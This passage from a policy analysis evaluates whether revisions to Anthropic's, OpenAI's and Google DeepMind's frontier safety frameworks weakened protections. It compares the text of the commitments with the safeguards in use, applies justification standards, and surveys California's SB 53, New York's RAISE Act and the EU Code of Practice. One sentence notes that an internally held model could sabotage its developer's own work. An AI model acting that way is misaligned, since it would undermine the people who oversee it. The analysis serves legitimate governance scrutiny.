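No one could have relied on the pause beforehand, either. A legislator or competitor reading the new policy in February 2026 could not have known that Anthropic would stop in November, and a reader in December does not know whether it will still be holding back in March. Amodei distinguishes voluntary from required restraint in his essay when he writes that safety depends on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back. He also writes that Anthropic would stop if it ceased to believe that AI can be built safely, but there is no procedure for establishing when the company has ceased to believe this.

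Strong written commitments also call for caution, because companies may not keep them. Anthropic continued training in its framework's first year without establishing the safety margin it had aimed for, and OpenAI allegedly never arranged the audits it had promised. Anthropic's old promise to pause was never really tested, and the company might have amended it as soon as keeping it became expensive. Still, because the promise was in writing, outsiders could have seen the breach or the amendment and objected.

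*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources and reports that many employees at both companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released. These sources cannot establish what share of the staff agrees, and worried employees are probably more willing to talk to a journalist. But their doubts expose a gap in the claim that safeguards in use did not fall, because a filter or a security team can stay as good as it was while the model it guards becomes far more dangerous.

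A pause in general release also does not restrict internal use. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe. This is right, because someone could steal the model, or it could sabotage the company's own work. The 14-day waiting period covers only one internal use.

### Verdicts based on conduct

If the test compared safeguards in use before and after each revision, several clause-by-clause verdicts would change.

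| Revision | Judged by its text | Judged by safeguards in use |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Fails | Undetermined |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Fails | Passes |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Fails | Fails, because persuasion tests stopped |
| Google DeepMind, February and September 2025 | Fails | Undetermined |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Fails | Probably passes so far |
| Competitor clauses of Anthropic (2024) and OpenAI (2025) | Fails | Probably passes, because neither company seems to have used its clause |

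OpenAI would do better if the test covered only cybersecurity. OpenAI says it has strengthened its cyber safeguards with every launch since February 2026, when it first released a model rated High in cybersecurity. For example, Astra refused 91.5% of hostile prompts, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Passes based on actual safeguards are easier to earn than passes based on the text. Developers add safeguards as their models improve, whatever their frameworks say, so a comparison with last year's safeguards will usually look favourable. It would be fairer to compare current safeguards with those the old text would have required for today's models, but that comparison depends on the text again. A verdict based on safeguards can also change while the text stays the same. For example, the February rewrite would start to fail if Anthropic relaxed its filters.

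Such a test also needs someone who can see what happens inside the company, which both developers have begun to allow. Anthropic works with embedded evaluators with access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot in November with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. If these assessors publish what they find, outsiders could learn that a safeguard has lapsed even if the framework hasn't been revised.

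## When a weakening could be justified

Every major revision of the three frameworks fails the justified reading of the test, under which a developer may lower protection if it has adequate reasons. In most cases, the developer gave no reason for at least one loss of protection. Where it did give a reason, the result depends on what counts as adequate.

### Four conditions

A full justification would meet four conditions. The developer must disclose that a commitment has become weaker and give a reason for that specific weakening. The reason must be of an acceptable kind, which excludes mere convenience. Finally, no milder change would have solved the problem.

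These conditions follow the doctrine of Hungary's Constitutional Court. According to Sulyok's summary, the court accepts a weakening only if it is strictly necessary for a competing right or constitutional aim and proportionate to that right or aim.

Companies have no constitution, so the aims that can justify a weakening must come from the purpose of a safety framework. A developer could justify one by showing that the old commitment conflicted with another protection, or that it did not protect anyone. Commercial pressure is not enough by itself, because a framework is supposed to hold when such pressure is strong.

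The hardest condition to meet is that no milder change would have been enough. Anthropic had a good reason for testing less often from 2024, but it could have kept a quick check every three months. The change would therefore fail the Hungarian standard, though it would pass if a good reason were sufficient. Strict necessity is probably too demanding while nobody knows which tests work best, but a developer can at least name the alternatives it rejected. The changelog in Anthropic's policy compares new rules with old ones, but not with intermediate options.

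### The reasons developers gave

| Reason | Example | Evidence that would support it | What the developer supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| The old threshold was wrong | Autonomy thresholds of Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Tests or threat analysis showing that models above the threshold cannot do the harm | Mostly conclusions |
| The science could not support the requirement | Anthropic's sixfold safety margin | A record of serious attempts that failed | A short account of its own shortfall |
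| The effort was better spent elsewhere | Anthropic's three-month testing interval | Staff time saved, and better tests afterwards | One example, a three-day delay |
| Rivals would not follow | Anthropic's promise to pause | A rival with a comparable model and weaker safeguards, and grounds to think a pause would raise the total risk | A general argument |
| None given | OpenAI's tests of fine-tuned models, Google DeepMind's threshold for automated cyberattacks | | Nothing |

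A developer could justify a weakening by showing that **the old threshold was wrong**. This is a factual claim that outsiders could check if the developer published its analysis. Anthropic wrote only that it now believed the autonomy abilities would not require ASL-3. OpenAI came closer to supplying evidence when it stopped tracking nuclear weapons risks, because it had already published experts' ratings of a model's answers.

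A correction is also more believable if the developer makes it long before any model reaches the threshold. Anthropic narrowed its rule on insiders shortly before the rule first applied. That looks suspicious, but people about to apply a rule also read it more closely and find its mistakes. A dated internal analysis, shown to an outside assessor, could settle whether Anthropic was correcting a mistake it had found this way.

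**The science could not support the requirement.** Anthropic admitted in 2024 that it could not predict the safety margin with confidence. This is good evidence because the company was reporting its own failure, but it shows only that the number was unreliable, not that a smaller margin would be enough. A developer that can't tell how close a model is to a threshold has a reason to stay further from it. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's Code of Practice for AI developers, applies this reasoning by requiring a safety margin that allows for tests that underestimate a model and safeguards that people get around. Anthropic could have kept the sixfold margin as a default until it had a better method.

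**A developer may argue that the effort was better spent elsewhere.** The Hungarian court would reject most such arguments, since it does not accept simplifying bureaucracy as a legitimate aim. That seems too strict for a safety framework, because people freed from one test may run a better one. But the developer should show that they did. Anthropic reported that its three-day delay gave its teams time to improve their methods and led to better evaluations, but it did not show how much more they would gain from another three months.

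**Rivals would not follow.** Anthropic supported this claim only with a forecast, writing that a situation in which one developer pauses while others press ahead "looks likely enough that we want to prepare for it". Keeping the old policy's exception for rivals would have been a milder response.

Developers gave no reason for many of the losses. These include Anthropic's promise to keep its finances ready for a pause, its coverage of nuclear weapons, OpenAI's commitment to outside audits and Google DeepMind's testing intervals. These losses fail the justified reading without further analysis, even though a good argument might exist for some of them, because otherwise a developer could stay silent and leave its readers to think of a defence.

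One weakening fits none of these groups. In July 2026, Anthropic narrowed its staff's guaranteed access to unredacted Risk Reports. Two protections conflicted in this case, because wide access helps employees notice omissions while secrecy helps prevent leaks. This conflict is the closest match to the Hungarian model. Anthropic disclosed and explained the change, and it limited the loss by giving the other staff minimally redacted copies. It did not explain why 200 readers was the right minimum, but this is probably the best-justified weakening in any of the three frameworks.

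### What the law requires

Two American states regulate changes to these frameworks, and California was the first to do so. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Such a developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, comply with it and review it at least once a year. If it makes a "material modification", it must "clearly and conspicuously publish" the new framework "and a justification for that modification within 30 days".

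A developer that fails to do so faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. The same maximum applies if a developer breaks its own framework or makes a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Even for the smallest company covered, $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue, so bad publicity is probably the greater deterrent.

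New York's RAISE Act has nearly the same clause. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make rules under it. Those rules could presumably specify what a justification must contain.

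The EU Code is one voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission can enforce the underlying rules from 2 August 2026, for example by requesting information or recalling a model.

| | California | New York | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Voluntary |
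| Changes covered | Material ones | Material ones | All |
| Explanation | Published justification | Published justification | Changelog saying "how and why" |
| Deadline | 30 days | 30 days | AI Office sees the unredacted text within five business days |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | None in the Code itself |

These duties require a developer to explain changes to its framework but do not forbid it to weaken the framework. California sets no standard for the justification, so a developer could comply by truthfully writing that a test was too expensive. The 30-day limit also allows a weaker rule to take effect before anyone outside the company learns the reason.

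The law also does not define "material modification", as DLA Piper (2025) points out, so the developer initially decides whether it owes an explanation. Anthropic described its changes in version 3.1 as "mostly clarificatory", although one of them narrowed the threshold for automated AI research. A developer that described similar changes to a document covered by SB 53 in the same way might conclude that it did not have to justify them.

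The EU Code comes closer to setting a minimum. Signatories must keep their frameworks "at least state-of-the-art", and they may proceed with a model only if they have determined that its risks are acceptable. The rule on acceptable risk resembles the promise that Anthropic withdrew from its policy in 2026, but each developer writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. The state-of-the-art rule compares a developer with the rest of the industry rather than with its own past, so a developer ahead of its rivals could fall back to their level without breaking the rule.

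Such rules can become stricter over time. According to Mitchell and Munro, the 1992 North American trade agreement said that governments "should not" relax environmental rules to attract investment, and this wording left the clause outside the agreement's dispute procedures. The agreement that replaced it uses "shall" and allows economic countermeasures against a government that breaks the rule.

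### Compliance documents and voluntary frameworks

The American laws require developers to justify changes only to the framework they must publish by law. Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a separate document to meet this publication requirement. In December 2025, Anthropic announced that its Frontier Compliance Framework would cover compliance with SB 53, while the RSP would remain voluntary. OpenAI designates its Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under California law and continues to use the Preparedness Framework for its own approach to the most serious risks.

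A company that weakens only its voluntary document can therefore argue that it owes no justification. The Attorney General could reply that the statute broadly defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risk, and that the voluntary document fits this definition. The company's argument seems stronger because the law requires one published framework and does not forbid others.

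Six of the twelve revisions came after SB 53 took effect, and five of those six were to the RSP. Anthropic had written that the law would ensure that developers' transparency practices "can't be abandoned quietly". Two months later, it withdrew its promise to pause, openly and with a long explanation, but the law probably did not require the explanation.

Keeping the documents separate is defensible, because a company would promise less if breaking any promise carried a penalty, and the voluntary texts can go beyond the legal minimum. But this leaves the most ambitious promises with the least legal protection.

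SB 53 still affects the voluntary documents in one way, by prohibiting materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. A developer that secretly stopped a practice its policy still described might violate this rule. Amending the policy openly would be safer, and would at least give outsiders a revision to examine.

The compliance documents can also preserve coverage that a voluntary framework loses. Anthropic published its compliance document, which covered cyberattacks and nuclear and radiological weapons, two months before the RSP dropped those subjects. Anthropic probably could not remove them from the compliance document altogether, since SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes both cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and expert-level help with such weapons. But the law does not specify how strong the safeguards have to be.

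Legal rules may also have weakened a voluntary framework. Version 3.1 of Google's framework provides for an extra review if there are "reasonable grounds to believe" that its adequacy has been "materially undermined", which is almost exactly the EU Code's wording. The same version narrowed the duty to reassess a modified model by adding a condition that resembles OpenAI's test for updating its model reports under EU law. Google DeepMind did not cite EU law as a reason for the change, but it may have replaced its own stricter rule with the European one.

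### Who approves a change

Anthropic has the clearest procedure. Its board must approve every change to the RSP, and the company publishes the new text by the day it takes effect, which is earlier than Californian law would require. The board only has to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust about a change, whereas Anthropic needs the Trust's approval for the outside reviewers of the Risk Reports that the RSP requires.

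The Safety Advisory Group or any of several executives can propose a change to OpenAI's compliance document, and the legal department oversees the process. OpenAI presents material changes to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of its Irish subsidiary "for oversight", which is weaker than requiring their approval. It then publishes the changes and its justifications within 30 days. Google DeepMind says "the appropriate corporate governance bodies" will review an updated framework, but does not name them.

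None of these procedures requires the people who approve a revision to determine whether protection has fallen. A board could ask for a page or two on that question, much like the special chapter Prieur wanted in impact studies.

The companies' public records of their changes also differ. Anthropic's changelog explains most of the changes it lists, but for the 2026 rewrite it only links to a separate announcement. Google DeepMind lists the changes in version 3.1 but gives very few reasons, and for earlier versions it provides only dates and links. OpenAI published a list of changes with its 2025 revision but left out the change to its tests of fine-tuned models.

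A redline is a copy that marks every deletion and insertion, so it shows changes even if the developer doesn't mention them. In May 2026, Anthropic's website offered redlines for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for 2.0, 2.1 or 3.0. The versions without redlines include both rewrites.

A 2025 dispute showed why it matters where a company discloses a change. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company might have abandoned an early promise concerning ASL-4. The outlet later clarified that Anthropic's version history did not highlight the change, but a redline linked from the same page discussed it. Anthropic's web entry for version 2.1 lists a new weapons threshold, the split of the AI research threshold and the commitment to reconsider all thresholds with each upgrade of its safeguards. Only the changelog inside the policy mentions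 that Anthropic dropped its commitment to define the next level's tests in advance.

A redline is less useful for a complete rewrite, where almost every line changes. A table that placed each old commitment beside its replacement, with the reason for weakening or dropping any of them, would be easier to check. Gaps in the reason column would show where the developer had given no reason.
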